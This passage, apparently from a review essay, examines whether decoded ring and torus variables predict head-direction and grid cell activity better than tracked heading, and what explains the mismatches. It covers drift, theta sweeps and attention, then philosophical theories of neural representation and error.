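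Rybakken and colleagues defined the "moments of drift" by the decoded angle's better fit, so the existence of 90 such moments can't be evidence that it fits better overall. If the decoded angle and the tracked heading were equally good but noisy, each would still fit better than the other at some moments. The comparison therefore also needs the number of moments when the tracked heading fit better, which is missing.

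The length of the moments is somewhat better evidence. A single spike smoothed with a width of 250 milliseconds has most of its effect within about 0.6 seconds, so isolated bursts of chance spikes should produce disagreements much shorter than two seconds. But the reported length is puzzling, because spike counts in 25.6-millisecond steps are so erratic that the summed difference would rarely stay above the threshold for nearly 80 steps in a row. The researchers may have smoothed the sums or joined neighbouring stretches, which would lengthen the moments, but the preprint mentions neither.

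The definition also affects the map of arrows, because the map covers only the selected moments, including any selected due to spike noise. The researchers could have avoided this by selecting moments with half of the cells and using the other half to test whether the decoded angle fit better. That would remove the circularity, but not label error or fluctuations shared across cells.

### A stricter test on grid cells

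Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, made a similar comparison with much better safeguards. Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, that fire when an animal is at any point of a triangular lattice on the floor. They are grouped into *modules*, and the lattices of cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets.

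Because the pattern repeats, a module's activity depends on where the animal is within a tile, but not on which tile it is in. An animal that leaves one tile at an edge enters the next at the opposite edge, so the module's activity is the same at matching points on opposite edges. Joining both pairs of edges turns the tile into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Two angles specify a position on a torus, just as one angle specifies a position on a ring.

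In this study the label is the rat's position on the floor, and the decoded variable is the position on the torus. If the cells followed floor position exactly, adding the torus position could not improve predictions of their activity, because every place on the floor corresponds to a single place on the torus.

Gardner and colleagues recorded six modules in three rats, with 65 to 149 grid cells per module after excluding cells that also responded strongly to head direction. The rats foraged in a square open field, 1.5 metres on each side, and on a "wagon-wheel" track, a raised circular path with two paths crossing inside it.

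The researchers decoded open-field activity using toroidal coordinates from the track, and vice versa, so the coordinates could not have adapted to chance features of the data they were tested on. This works only if each cell keeps its place on the torus in both environments, and the cells largely did. The centres of a cell's firing on the two tori were 31.5 degrees apart on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers paired cells at random.

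They also left the predicted cell out of the decoding, which removes circularity.

Their last safeguard dealt with label error. The tracking device sat about 4 cm above the rat's head, so when the head tilted by an angle $\alpha$, the recorded position was off by $4\tan\alpha$ cm. The average error was 1.5 cm, equivalent to a tilt of about 20 degrees. They couldn't remove this error from the label, so they added random noise of the same size to the decoded position. For a module with 60 cm spacing, 1.5 cm is 2.5% of the spacing, or 9 degrees on the torus.

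In the linear example, this safeguard removes a lead that came only from label error but not one that came from shared fluctuation. With label error alone, adding noise of variance 0.25 to the mean of 20 other neurons lowers its explained share from 0.476 to $1/(2\times1.30)=0.385$, just below the 0.40 of the faulty label. With both label error and a shared fluctuation of variance 0.25, the label explains 0.356 and the mean with added noise still explains 0.448.

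Gardner and colleagues measured fit in bits per spike and in explained deviance, and cross-validated the explained deviance. The table shows where position on the torus fit the activity significantly better than position on the floor did (P below 0.001), and gives the P value where it did not.

| Module | Cells | Information, open field | Information, track | Deviance, open field | Deviance, track |
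|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 93 | torus | none (0.586) | torus | torus |
| R2 | 149 | torus | torus | torus | torus |
| R3 | 145 | torus | torus | torus | torus |
| Q1 | 94 | torus | torus | torus | torus |
| Q2 | 65 | torus | torus | torus | torus |
| S1 | 73 | none (1.000) | none (1.000) | torus | none (1.000) |

The torus had the advantage in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions are in module S1, and in those the torus did clearly worse. The tests were one-sided, so a P value of 1.000 means that the difference went strongly the other way. On the track, for example, the S1 cells conveyed far more information about position on the floor than about position on the torus. The test statistic was 129 out of a possible 2,701, and no difference would give about 1,350. The fourth exception, R1 on the track, was close to a tie.

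S1 was also the only module from its rat, and again, cells recorded together aren't independent evidence. The advantage is consistent in two of the three animals, apart from the tie in R1, and mostly absent in the third.

Gardner and colleagues found no torus in S1 during sleep and suggested that the module might have had too few cells. That can't be the whole reason for S1's poor result in waking, because Q2 had fewer cells and the torus won every comparison there. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi's reanalysis of the same recordings, *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025), suggests a better explanation. It scored how closely each module's data resemble an ideal torus, from 0 to 1, with separate scores for the two loops and the hollow inside. With the same selection of cells, S1 scored 0.60 for the loops and only 0.34 for the hollow, while Q2 scored 0.62 and 0.64.

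If the torus in S1 was indistinct, the decoded position was probably inaccurate. In the linear example, the mean of three other neurons explains 0.375, less than the faulty label does, even though the neurons follow $s$ and not the label. So the result for S1 doesn't show that its cells follow floor position more closely than other grid cells do.

Gardner and colleagues' safeguards also don't remove a difference in resolution between the two models. They divided both the floor and the torus into 15 by 15 bins. In the open field, a floor bin was 10 cm wide. Di Sarra and colleagues estimated that the modules' spacing ranged from about 59 to 121 cm, so a torus bin corresponded to about 4 to 8 cm. The floor model therefore had a coarser map of each firing field, which could have reduced its accuracy somewhat. Gardner and colleagues considered the bins fine enough for the smallest fields. Coarse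 bins should also handicap the floor model most in the modules with the smallest spacing, S1 and R1, but the torus did worst in those two.

This is much stronger evidence that a decoded variable can beat a label without circularity than the head-direction comparisons provide. It also makes simple tracking error an unlikely explanation, at least the kind that the added noise imitates. Real tracking errors last as long as the head stays tilted, and the added noise may not have reproduced that. Shared fluctuation also remains a possible explanation.

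### Simulations in which the true variable is known

Nobody knows the true value of the variable that recorded cells follow, but researchers choose it in a simulation, so any gap there between the decoded variable and the truth must come from the decoding. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (Kang, Xu and Morozov, 2021) simulated grid cells and head-direction cells along a real rat's path and checked whether persistent cohomology found the right shape.

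About 20 idealised grid cells were enough to find the torus reliably, or about 80 when the spikes were as irregular as is typical in the cortex. Recordings had to last at least 100 seconds. The researchers shifted, rotated and scaled each decoded path to fit the true one. When the simulated firing had no spiking noise, the average distance between the two paths was almost always no more than 4 cm, in an enclosure 180 cm across. Spiking noise produced more paths that fit badly.

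Adding cells to the simulation compensated for spiking noise and small firing fields, but not for firing fields that departed too far from a common pattern. When the departure was too large, each additional cell added more irregularity than structure, and the method failed however many cells were included.

The method also requires the position on the ring or torus to change much more slowly than the neurons spike, so that a firing rate averaged over many spikes reflects roughly one position. Kang and colleagues averaged over 200 milliseconds. In the mouse recordings, smoothing over 250 milliseconds makes this condition harder to meet whenever the mouse turns its head quickly, and the smoothing itself will then cause errors in the decoded angle.

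Mixed populations cause a different problem. The simulated torus was still detectable after unrelated cells were added, as long as there were fewer than two per grid cell. When Kang and colleagues mixed grid cells with head-direction cells in similar numbers, they found the combined shape, which has three loops. When one type greatly outnumbered the other, they found only the shape of the larger group. So a clean ring or torus doesn't rule out a second variable encoded by a minority of the cells.

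One solution is to first group the cells by how closely their firing is correlated, without using the animal's behaviour. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, did this with 483 grid cells from one of Gardner and colleagues' rats. Two standard visualisation methods showed no recognisable shape in the full set. The activity of one group of 75 cells had three loops, one matching head direction and two matching the axes of the grid. The same approach recovered the ring of head-direction cells in slow-wave sleep, where earlier methods had failed.

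However, sorting by correlation will tend to group cells whether they follow the same variable or just share a fluctuation. A variable decoded from such a group could then predict activity better than the label does, and testing on held-out units wouldn't remove that advantage.

Kang and colleagues' simulations don't cover this possibility, because the researchers drew the noise for each cell independently. The simulations support the claim that topological decoding can recover the right variable when enough cells follow it and the rest of each cell's variation is independent of the other cells.

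Di Sarra and colleagues simulated a shared fluctuation in 75 model grid cells with regular lattices of firing fields. They made all the firing rates rise and fall together, most strongly at about 4 and 8 cycles per second, as in the real recordings. The simulated cells consistently produced a torus much like the real one with these oscillations, but did not do so reliably without them, even though the firing fields were just as regular. So a shared fluctuation that carries no information about position can make the expected shape easier to find.

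The real spikes gave a similar result. When di Sarra and colleagues shifted each spike by a random amount, typically more than 100 to 500 milliseconds depending on the module, the torus disappeared, but the cells' lattices on the floor stayed almost as regular. Gardner and colleagues had looked for the torus in the 15,000 moments with the most activity. When di Sarra and colleagues picked moments at random instead, the real data and the simulations with oscillations looked much less like a torus.

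These results concern the shape of the data, and di Sarra and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between the torus and the floor. The oscillations may not have affected that comparison much. If a module's cells cover the torus evenly, a rise in all their firing rates doesn't move the decoded position, because it pulls equally in every direction. But with only 65 cells, the coverage is unlikely to be perfectly even, so the oscillations could affect the decoded position and help it predict the activity of the cell that was left out. Adding the phase of the oscillation to the floor-position model would show how much of the torus's predictive advantage depends on this.

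## What do the neurons follow when they depart from the tracked heading?

The departures that Rybakken and colleagues found lasted about two seconds on average and seemed to depend on the mouse's location. If the camera measured heading correctly at those moments, the cells either misrepresented heading, because of drift or distortion, or accurately represented something else, such as future heading, gaze or attention. These explanations predict different patterns, and experimenters have tested several of them by controlling what the animal can see, smell or chase.

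### Anticipation of future heading

Head-direction cells often fire slightly early, matching the direction the head will face a few hundredths of a second later. *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination* (Lozano, Page and colleagues, 2017) reports a lead of about 48 milliseconds in the rat retrosplenial cortex, a region that combines visual landmarks with the sense of direction. Cells in the postsubiculum fired later. *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation* (Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues, 2023) reports anticipatory firing in the mouse thalamus too.

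If the cells follow a future heading, the decoded angle should run ahead of the tracked heading during turns and match it when the head is still. The lead in degrees should grow with the speed of the turn. At 200 degrees per second, a 48-millisecond lead is about 10 degrees. Shifting the tracked heading by the lead time should remove the difference.

In Rybakken and colleagues' data, no such shift eliminated the gap. Anticipation is also too brief to explain their two-second moments. Even with the longer of their two average lags, 95 milliseconds, the mouse would have to turn its head at about 380 degrees per second to move the angle by one 36-degree sector. To keep that up for two seconds, it would have to spin around twice. Anticipation probably accounts for only a small part of the mismatch.

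### Drift when landmarks disappear

If the gap between decoded and tracked heading comes from drift, it should grow while landmarks are missing and close when they return, and every cell should shift by the same angle.

Ajabi and colleagues tested this with calcium imaging, in which a small microscope on the head films a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires. They recorded up to 255 cells at once in the anterodorsal thalamus of three mice. Each mouse moved freely on a 20-cm-wide platform in the middle of a 90-cm-wide cylindrical screen. The screen was black except for one vertical white stripe, and an opaque dome kept out other light.

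The researchers trained a decoder on the tracked heading while the stripe stayed still. Its median error in these conditions was 5.96 degrees. They then switched the stripe off for two minutes and back on for two minutes, 90 degrees from its old position. They did this four times per session.

When the stripe came back, the decoded heading usually rotated to match its new position, which the researchers call a reset. Of the 126 dark periods that came after a shift of the stripe, they kept the 103 that followed a correct reset. During a reset, the bump of activity moved smoothly through all the angles in between, and no second bump appeared at the new direction. Some resets took more than 30 seconds, during which the cells' activity was consistent with a single heading that matched neither the room nor the stripe.

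Tracking error can't explain a 90-degree gap whose timing and direction the experimenters chose. After a reset, the heading signaled by the cells was off by 90 degrees relative to the room but about right relative to the stripe, so whether it was wrong depends on which reference we use.

In the dark, the decoded heading drifted more than it had with the stripe on. It drifted in no particular direction during the first dark period, but in later ones it tended to move back towards its orientation at the start of the session, so something other than the stripe was still influencing it. This tendency to return was much stronger when the mice had seen the shifted stripe for only 20 seconds. The researchers' network model reproduced the difference by letting connections between head-direction cells and the room's other, unmoved cues change slowly with experience, so the old connections still had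 the most influence after 20 seconds.

Ajabi and colleagues also rotated the stripe slowly for seven minutes, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The decoded heading rotated with it, although the animal's balance organs signalled no such rotation. After the stripe disappeared, the decoded heading kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed, and began to settle once it neared its original orientation. This suggests that recent experience can give drift a direction.

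Recordings from young rats show that some of the error arises when the ring's alignment with the world slips. In *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018) recorded thalamic cells in pups aged 12 to 21 days. At 13 and 14 days, before the pups' eyes had opened, the cells had stable preferred directions in a box 20 cm across but not in one 62 cm across. Pairs of cells still kept the same angle between their preferred directions in the larger box, so the ring itself was intact.

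Bassett and colleagues built a decoder from the cells' tuning in the small box and applied it in the large one. The decoded heading turned in proportion to the head, but less far. If, for example, it turned 70% as far as the head, a 100-degree turn to the right would leave an error of 30 degrees, and an equal turn back would cancel it. Errors build up when the pup turns more one way than the other. In the large box, the decoded and actual headings diverged by 12 to 13 degrees per second.

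The landmarks don't have to be visual. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded head-direction cells in mice that had gone blind at about a month old. The cells were stable and more sharply tuned than those of sighted mice in the dark, and rotating a visual cue had no effect on them. When the researchers removed the mouse, rotated the unwashed floor and put the mouse back, the cells' preferred directions rotated with the floor. Shaving the whiskers made almost no difference. But when the researchers destroyed the smell-sensing neurons of blind mice, the preferred directions drifted, though the cells kept their relations to one another.

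These experiments show that head-direction cells can carry a coherent but wrong heading, but not that this happened in the New York recordings, where nobody was removing landmarks. With a stable stripe, the decoder of Ajabi and colleagues was within 6 degrees of the tracked heading half the time, and part of that error must come from decoding noise. That median doesn't rule out larger gaps during a tenth of a session. If drift caused the two-second moments, the gap should widen gradually as the mouse turns and close when a landmark corrects the drift. A tracking fault would be more likely to make the gap open and close abruptly. The time course of each moment would therefore be more useful than the average length for telling the two apart.

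### Changes in gain and in certainty

Heading didn't account for all of the thalamic cells' activity in the stripe experiments. Ajabi and colleagues trained a neural network to map the activity at each moment to a point on a disc. The angle had to match the tracked heading, and the distance from the centre was free to capture the remaining variation. That distance closely followed the population's total activity relative to baseline, which they call *network gain*. On the ring, a change in gain makes the bump taller or shorter without moving it.

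Gain dropped when the stripe disappeared. It also dropped during resets, and more during fast resets than slow ones. Just before the stripe came back, gain was similar for fast and slow resets. When the researchers added gain to a standard ring attractor model, the model correctly classified 71% of resets as fast or slow. Always guessing the larger group would have been right for 22 of 42 resets, or 52%. A weaker bump may be easier to move, but nobody changed the gain directly, so the recordings show only that low gain and fast resets occur together.

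In the dark, gain depended on the internal heading. It stayed high when the internal heading pointed to where the stripe had been and fell when it pointed the opposite way, so the cells kept a trace of a landmark that was no longer visible. This could help a decoded angle predict activity better than the tracked heading does, because tuning curves fitted to the decoded angle can capture a rise in activity tied to that angle. Curves fitted to the tracked heading can't do so once the two angles have drifted apart. With the stripe on, gain was about the same in every direction, so the effect should be small in a well-lit box with stable landmarks.

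Certainty could also affect the angle. In *Combining sampling and attractor dynamics in spiking models of head direction systems*, Pjanovic, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the bump moves rapidly because of uncertainty about how fast the head is turning. At each instant, the network samples one plausible turning speed and uses it to update the heading estimate. When the turning signals are unreliable, the sampled speeds vary more and the bump moves more erratically. A brief departure from heading would then be one of many plausible estimates, and other brain areas could read the uncertainty from the spread of those estimates. The model fits the known loss of precision with poor cues, but a network in which the fluctuations are only noise would fit it too. One of the model's more specific predictions is that voltages in different cells should fluctuate together below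 the spike threshold.

### Distortion by the surroundings

Rybakken and colleagues suspected from their map of arrows that the box itself distorts the mouse's sense of direction. If so, the error at each place should repeat whenever the mouse returns there, and rearranging the walls or landmarks should change it.

Nearby landmarks are one possible cause of such a pattern. A few steps barely change the direction of a distant mountain, but they can noticeably change the direction of a mark on a nearby wall. In the mouse's box, a mark in the middle of a short wall is 26.5 cm from the centre. If the mouse moves 10 cm to one side of the centre, the direction of the mark changes by about 21 degrees. If the mouse's brain treated the mark as distant, its estimate of heading would be off by that amount, with opposite signs on the two sides of the box. In the apparatus of Ajabi and colleagues, the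 same error could reach only about 12 degrees, at the edge of the platform.

The rat pups provide some evidence that the shape of the surroundings affects the cells. Bassett and colleagues found that drift was slower near the corners of the large box, and that cells were less stable in a circular enclosure with the same total wall length. But drift was faster near the walls than in the centre, probably because the pups turned their heads faster there. Turning behaviour could also affect the map of arrows. If the network registers too little of each turn, and the animal habitually turns one way in one part of the box, the errors will depend on place even if the walls have no direct effect on the cells.

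### Movement, body and gaze

A mouse usually walks in roughly the direction its head points, so movement direction and heading are easy to confuse unless the animal walks backwards. *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease* (Castegnaro, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats learned to walk backwards along a track. Their head-direction cells continued to follow the head, while the timing of spikes in the hippocampus followed the direction of movement. Flies have separate cells for movement direction, but researchers have not found clear equivalents in mammals. These findings count against movement direction as a general explanation for why classical head-direction cells depart from the tracked heading.

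Some direction cells respond even when the head doesn't move. Sit and Goard (2023), in *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, kept mice's heads fixed and rotated their surroundings. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex were tuned to the mouse's orientation relative to those surroundings. This fits with the resets in the thalamus, where cells followed heading relative to a landmark.

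Gaze is harder to rule out. If the cells follow gaze, the decoded angle should shift when the eyes move but the head stays still. Neither the study by Ajabi and colleagues nor the rat study described next included eye tracking, so neither can distinguish a shift of gaze from an error in heading.

### A direction that swings from side to side

The clearest case of "head-direction cells" following something other than the tracked heading comes from rats. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded 384 to 1,522 cells per session from 16 rats, mostly in the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are common, and the neighbouring parasubiculum. When a rat runs, activity in these areas rises and falls eight to ten times a second. This theta rhythm divides the spikes into packets about 125 milliseconds long.

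Almost 30% of the cells (3,632 of 12,300) had stable tuning to head direction. Their tuning curves were broad, averaging about 112 degrees. By the usual criterion these are head-direction cells, and their activity roughly followed the head over several seconds.

Vollan and colleagues then decoded a direction for each theta cycle by comparing the activity in the middle of the cycle with the average activity for each head direction. In 86% of all runs of three cycles, the decoded direction alternated between the left and right of the head from one cycle to the next. The most common offsets were about 20 degrees on either side, and about 28 degrees in the three rats with the most cells, where decoding should be most accurate. The researchers call the decoded signal *internal direction*.

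The head wasn't swinging, and the alternation did not follow its small sideways and vertical movements or the rat's footsteps. The alternation continued in darkness and during rapid eye movement sleep. Gaze is an unlikely explanation, since the eyes would have to jump about 40 degrees eight times a second.

Directional cells that fired in time with the theta rhythm were tuned more strongly to internal direction than to the tracked heading. A smaller group without this rhythm, many of them in deeper layers or neighbouring areas, consistently followed the tracked heading, as expected of classical head-direction cells.

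The decoder used all the recorded cells, including the one being tested, so the decoded direction had a circular advantage in predicting that cell's activity. With hundreds of cells, this advantage should be slight. It would also apply to the classical cells, yet they still followed the tracked heading more closely than the decoded direction. The researchers also recovered the internal direction with unsupervised methods that found a ring in the activity of the rhythmic cells.

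Grid cells carry a signal related to internal direction. Within each theta cycle, the position decoded from their activity starts near the rat and moves outwards in a nearly straight line, for about 22 cm on average. These *theta sweeps* pointed to the same side of the head as internal direction in 73% of cycles. On narrow raised tracks, the sweeps extended over the edge into places where the rat had never been. The timing of spikes in pairs of cells suggests that the direction cells steer the sweeps, partly through cells that respond to both position and direction.

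A swing of 20 degrees to the left in one theta cycle and 20 degrees to the right in the next averages out to the tracked heading. This is why an ordinary tuning curve makes these cells look like broadly tuned head-direction cells, even though the tracked heading differs from the direction they encode in almost every cycle.

However, the swing can't account for the mismatch in the mouse recordings. It repeats about four times a second, so smoothing the spikes with a width of 100 milliseconds, as the team that fitted a loop did, reduces a 20-degree swing to less than one degree. The 250 milliseconds that Rybakken and colleagues used would erase it. According to Castegnaro and colleagues, classical cells in the anterodorsal thalamus also lack the theta rhythm. These cells probably made up most of the thalamic sample. Sorting the mouse cells by rhythm would be a simple check. If the decoded angle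 also predicts the non-rhythmic cells better than the tracked heading does, the explanation has to be something slower than theta.

### Why the direction might alternate

Ji, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, explain the swing by adding fatigue to a ring attractor. The input $h_i$ to cell $i$ changes as

$$\tau_h\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_j J_{ij}f(h_j)-a_i+I_i,$$

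where $f(h_j)$ is the firing rate of cell $j$, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $I_i$ is a sensory input that is strongest for cells preferring the actual heading. The term $a_i$ is the fatigue, which neuroscientists call *firing-rate adaptation*:

$$\tau_a\frac{da_i}{dt}=-a_i+m f(h_i).$$

Fatigue builds up while the cell fires and fades when the cell is quiet. The constant $\tau_a$ is much larger than $\tau_h$, so fatigue lags behind firing. The strength of the fatigue is set by $m$.

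Suppose the rat is running north. The bump forms over the cells that prefer north, and these begin to tire. The bump then slides to fresher cells on one side, say the west, but the sensory input still favours north and keeps it from going far. By the next theta cycle, the cells on the west side are the tired ones, so the bump slides to the east. The theta rhythm strengthens and weakens the sensory input, which keeps the swings in time with theta.

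In simulations of straight runs, the internal direction swung 17 degrees to either side. That is close to the recorded value, but the researchers chose several of the model's settings to make its cells resemble real ones, so the match is only weak evidence for the model. When the simulated head turns, the bump leads it by an angle proportional to the turning speed. Without theta input, the same network behaves like classical head-direction cells and still anticipates the head's direction. Anticipation and left-right swings could therefore have the same cause.

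Ji and colleagues tested some predictions on existing recordings from the anteroventral thalamus, a neighbour of the anterodorsal nucleus that does contain theta-rhythmic direction cells. Thirty cells tended to fire on every second theta cycle, as we would expect if the bump reached them only when it swung to their side. As predicted, these cells had broader tuning than the other direction cells. But any mechanism that swings the bump would broaden the tuning curves, so this result supports the swing more than fatigue as its cause. A more specific prediction is that a cell fires progressively earlier in the theta cycle as the head turns through its preferred direction. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, reports that this also held in the anteroventral recordings.

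A 2026 conference abstract, *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks*, proposes a rival mechanism, a pattern generator that spans both halves of the brain and resembles the circuits that alternate the legs in walking. When the researchers suppressed activity in one hemisphere, both the sweeps and the internal direction shifted towards the opposite side. A single ring with fatigue has no built-in left and right, so it doesn't predict this shift without further assumptions. Real circuits could combine both mechanisms.

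### Attention, goals and the next move

These findings do not settle what internal direction represents. Vollan and colleagues (2025) proposed that it helps the rat sample its surroundings. They simulated an agent that always chose the sweep overlapping least with its previous sweeps. On a straight path, its sweeps alternated between about 33 degrees to the left and right. Ji and colleagues suggested that the cells might encode the direction the animal intends to move.

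Newer experiments have distinguished between some of these possibilities. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (2026), Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues had rats chase food that hung from a fishing rod and moved unpredictably, so the rats had to watch it constantly (Norwegian SciTech News, *The Brain's Searchlight*, 2026). The sweeps' wide left-right pattern narrowed and pointed at the food, even when the rat couldn't reach it (Mesa, *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, 2026). When the rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the animal did.

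During most of a chase, the head also points at the food, so heading and attention predict the same activity. The moments when the rat has lost the food are more informative. Even then, a signal that turns before the head does could be anticipation of the next turn. The rat is probably also about to look at the food, so the signal could be following gaze, which can't be ruled out without recording the eyes. The study's preprint was titled *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s spatial navigation circuit*, while the journal version uses the phrase "adaptive modulation". Edvard Moser, one of the researchers, told Mesa that he thinks the signal is attention, but that showing this would also require evidence that the animal is ignoring something else.

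A maze experiment deals better with anticipation. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed recordings from five rats in a maze of hexagonal platforms. Each rat moved towards an unmarked goal by repeatedly waiting on a platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then stepping onto one of them. The available platforms often lay off the direct route, and the rats turned around while they waited, so the directions of the head, the movement and the goal often differed.

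Across 137,651 sweeps, sweep direction followed the direction of the goal most closely, movement direction less closely and head direction least. The sweeps pointed at the goal more consistently before correct choices than before wrong ones, even after the researchers controlled for distance to the goal. During the waits, sweep direction did not correlate significantly with where the rat had just faced or moved, or with where it would face or move next. This is strong evidence against explaining these sweeps as anticipation or as an intended next step.

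But Yu and colleagues recorded place cells in the hippocampus, which fire at particular locations, rather than direction cells. Their result applies to internal direction only if direction cells steer hippocampal sweeps as they appear to steer those of grid cells. This is plausible because Vollan and colleagues (2025) found that hippocampal sweeps follow entorhinal ones by about 19 milliseconds and usually point to the same side.

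Attention may matter more than the rapid swing for the mouse recordings. If a direction signal stays on one object for a second or two, smoothing won't remove its departure from heading. The departure would also vary with the animal's location, because the direction to the object changes across the box. But the rat evidence comes from theta-rhythmic cells, and the mismatch in mice also appears in thalamic cells that probably lack the rhythm. Drift with frequent correction seems the likelier biological explanation for those cells, since experiments have produced drift in the same nucleus.

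### Tests that separate the explanations

In the first four explanations in the table, the cells follow an incorrect value of heading in the room. In the others, they follow a different quantity, either instead of heading or in addition to it.

| Kind | Explanation | Signature | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Drift | The gap grows as the animal turns, and all cells shift by the same angle | Remove the landmarks, then restore one and see whether the gap closes |
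| Wrong value | Anchoring to a landmark that has moved | The gap equals the landmark's shift | Rotate the landmark and leave the room as it was |
| Wrong value | Distortion by the surroundings | The gap depends on place and repeats on each visit | Rearrange the walls, and check the heading with a second camera |
| Wrong value | Fluctuation due to uncertainty | The angle varies rapidly, and more so when cues are poor | Make the turning signals less reliable and measure the spread |
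| Different quantity | Future heading | The lead grows with turning speed and vanishes when the head is still | Shift the tracked heading in time |
| Different quantity | Movement direction | The gap appears when the animal moves sideways or backwards | Train the animal to walk backwards |
| Different quantity | Gaze | The angle shifts when only the eyes move | Track the eyes along with the head |
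| Different quantity | Alternating internal direction | The angle swings about 20 degrees to each side on successive theta cycles | Decode each theta cycle separately, and sort the cells by rhythm |
| Different quantity | Attention or a goal | The angle points at an object or place, wherever the head points | Put the target where the animal can't go, and record head and eyes |
| Different quantity, added to heading | Network gain | Activity rises and falls while the angle stays the same | Add total activity to the tracked-heading model and compare the fits again |

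## Does better prediction show what a variable represents?

Drift is an error only if head-direction cells represent heading. If they represent something else, a bump that has moved away from the heading may be in the right place. Even if the decoded angle predicts the cells' firing better than the tracked heading does, that alone does not show that the cells represent the decoded angle instead of heading. That conclusion also requires the premise that cells represent whichever variable best predicts their firing, which we can call the best-predictor rule.

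The best-predictor rule gives the wrong answer for a compass. Suppose a hiker's compass lies next to a steel knife and the needle points 30 degrees east of north. The local magnetic field predicts the needle's direction better than north does, so by the rule the compass indicates the local field, and does so correctly. But we would normally say that the compass is wrong about north, which is possible only if it represents north. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about beliefs. Whether the belief that today is sunny is true depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine and not about heat. So if heading sometimes predicts the cells' activity badly, the cells may not represent heading, but they may also represent it and sometimes get it wrong, a possibility the rule leaves out.

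There is also something odd about treating the decoded angle as a rival to heading. It is an estimate of where the activity lies on the ring, so it describes the vehicle, and saying that the cells represent it is like saying that a compass needle represents the position of the needle. Let $\theta$ be the heading, $b$ the position of the bump and $x$ the firing. If heading affects the firing only by moving the bump, then information theory guarantees that

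$$I(x;\theta)\le I(x;b),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. The same inequality holds for gaze or the direction of food, if that is what moves the bump. A sufficiently accurate reading of the bump will therefore predict the firing at least as well as any of these outside quantities, whichever of them the cells are about. A comparison between two outside quantities, such as heading and gaze, is more informative.

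### The disjunction problem

In the 1980s, several philosophers who tried to explain representation in terms of causes encountered the best-predictor rule. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, described it as a principle built into such theories, that a symbol represents "what it correlates with best", and showed that it rules out error, a difficulty called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose one kind of situation, S, usually causes a symbol to occur, and another, T, occasionally does. The symbol correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone, so by the rule it means "S or T" and is true in both cases, whereas we want to say that it means S and is false when T causes it.

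Suppose a cell prefers north, and the head points north in 90 of the 100 moments when the cell fires most. In the other 10, the head points north-east, and the cell fires because the bump has drifted 45 degrees to north. Adding "or drift has moved the bump to north" to the description "the head points north" makes it true in all 100 moments. But the longer description would fit any other recording just as well, because we can count whatever moved the bump as drift.

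The disjunction fits the cells' activity better but explains less of the mouse's behavior. Suppose the mouse then runs for its nest and misses by 45 degrees. An error in the cells explains the miss if they represent heading, but if they represent the disjunction, there was no error and we need another explanation.

Fodor thought that we can tell error from disjunctive content only when we know what something is for. A voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero. We take the reading to mean "no voltage" rather than "no voltage or corrosion" because we know the device is for measuring voltage. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. A coin isn't for measuring either, so we have no reason to say that it represents one and that the other causes it to misrepresent the first.

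Fodor later proposed a solution that doesn't rely on purposes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. If a symbol means S, then T causes it in error when T causes it only because S does, while S would cause it even if T didn't. This works fairly well when an experimenter moves a landmark stripe, which can pull the bump to the wrong place only because the mouse's brain has linked the stripe to a heading. It works less well for random drift, which doesn't seem to depend on the bump's link to heading, since the bump also wanders during sleep, when heading has no influence on it.

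### Information and what a signal was developed to carry

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, started from a strict definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty is that information should survive being passed along a chain. If each link were only 91% reliable, two links together could be as little as 83% reliable, and the information would disappear although every link had passed it on.

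This differs from the bits per spike that neuroscientists calculate, which are an average over many signals. Dretske argued that such an average measures how much information a channel carries, but not what any particular signal is about. So even on an information-based theory of representation like his, showing that the decoded angle gives a higher information rate doesn't establish what the neurons represent.

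Under Dretske's definition, information can't be false, so nothing can carry the information that the head is pointing north when it isn't. Whether the cells carry information about heading at other times depends on what we hold fixed. Dretske allowed us to ignore possibilities such as a broken spring when asking what information a gauge carries, and called the fixed background "channel conditions". The bump can carry information about heading, at least to within a few degrees, if stable landmarks count as part of this background, but not if we have to allow for drift at every moment.

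To explain how a state can misrepresent something, Dretske distinguished the information the state carries now from the information it was developed to carry. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to indicate water, even where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. Similarly, a child who learns to tell birds from other animals develops an internal state that responds to birds. When an aeroplane later triggers that state, the child falsely believes the aeroplane is a bird.

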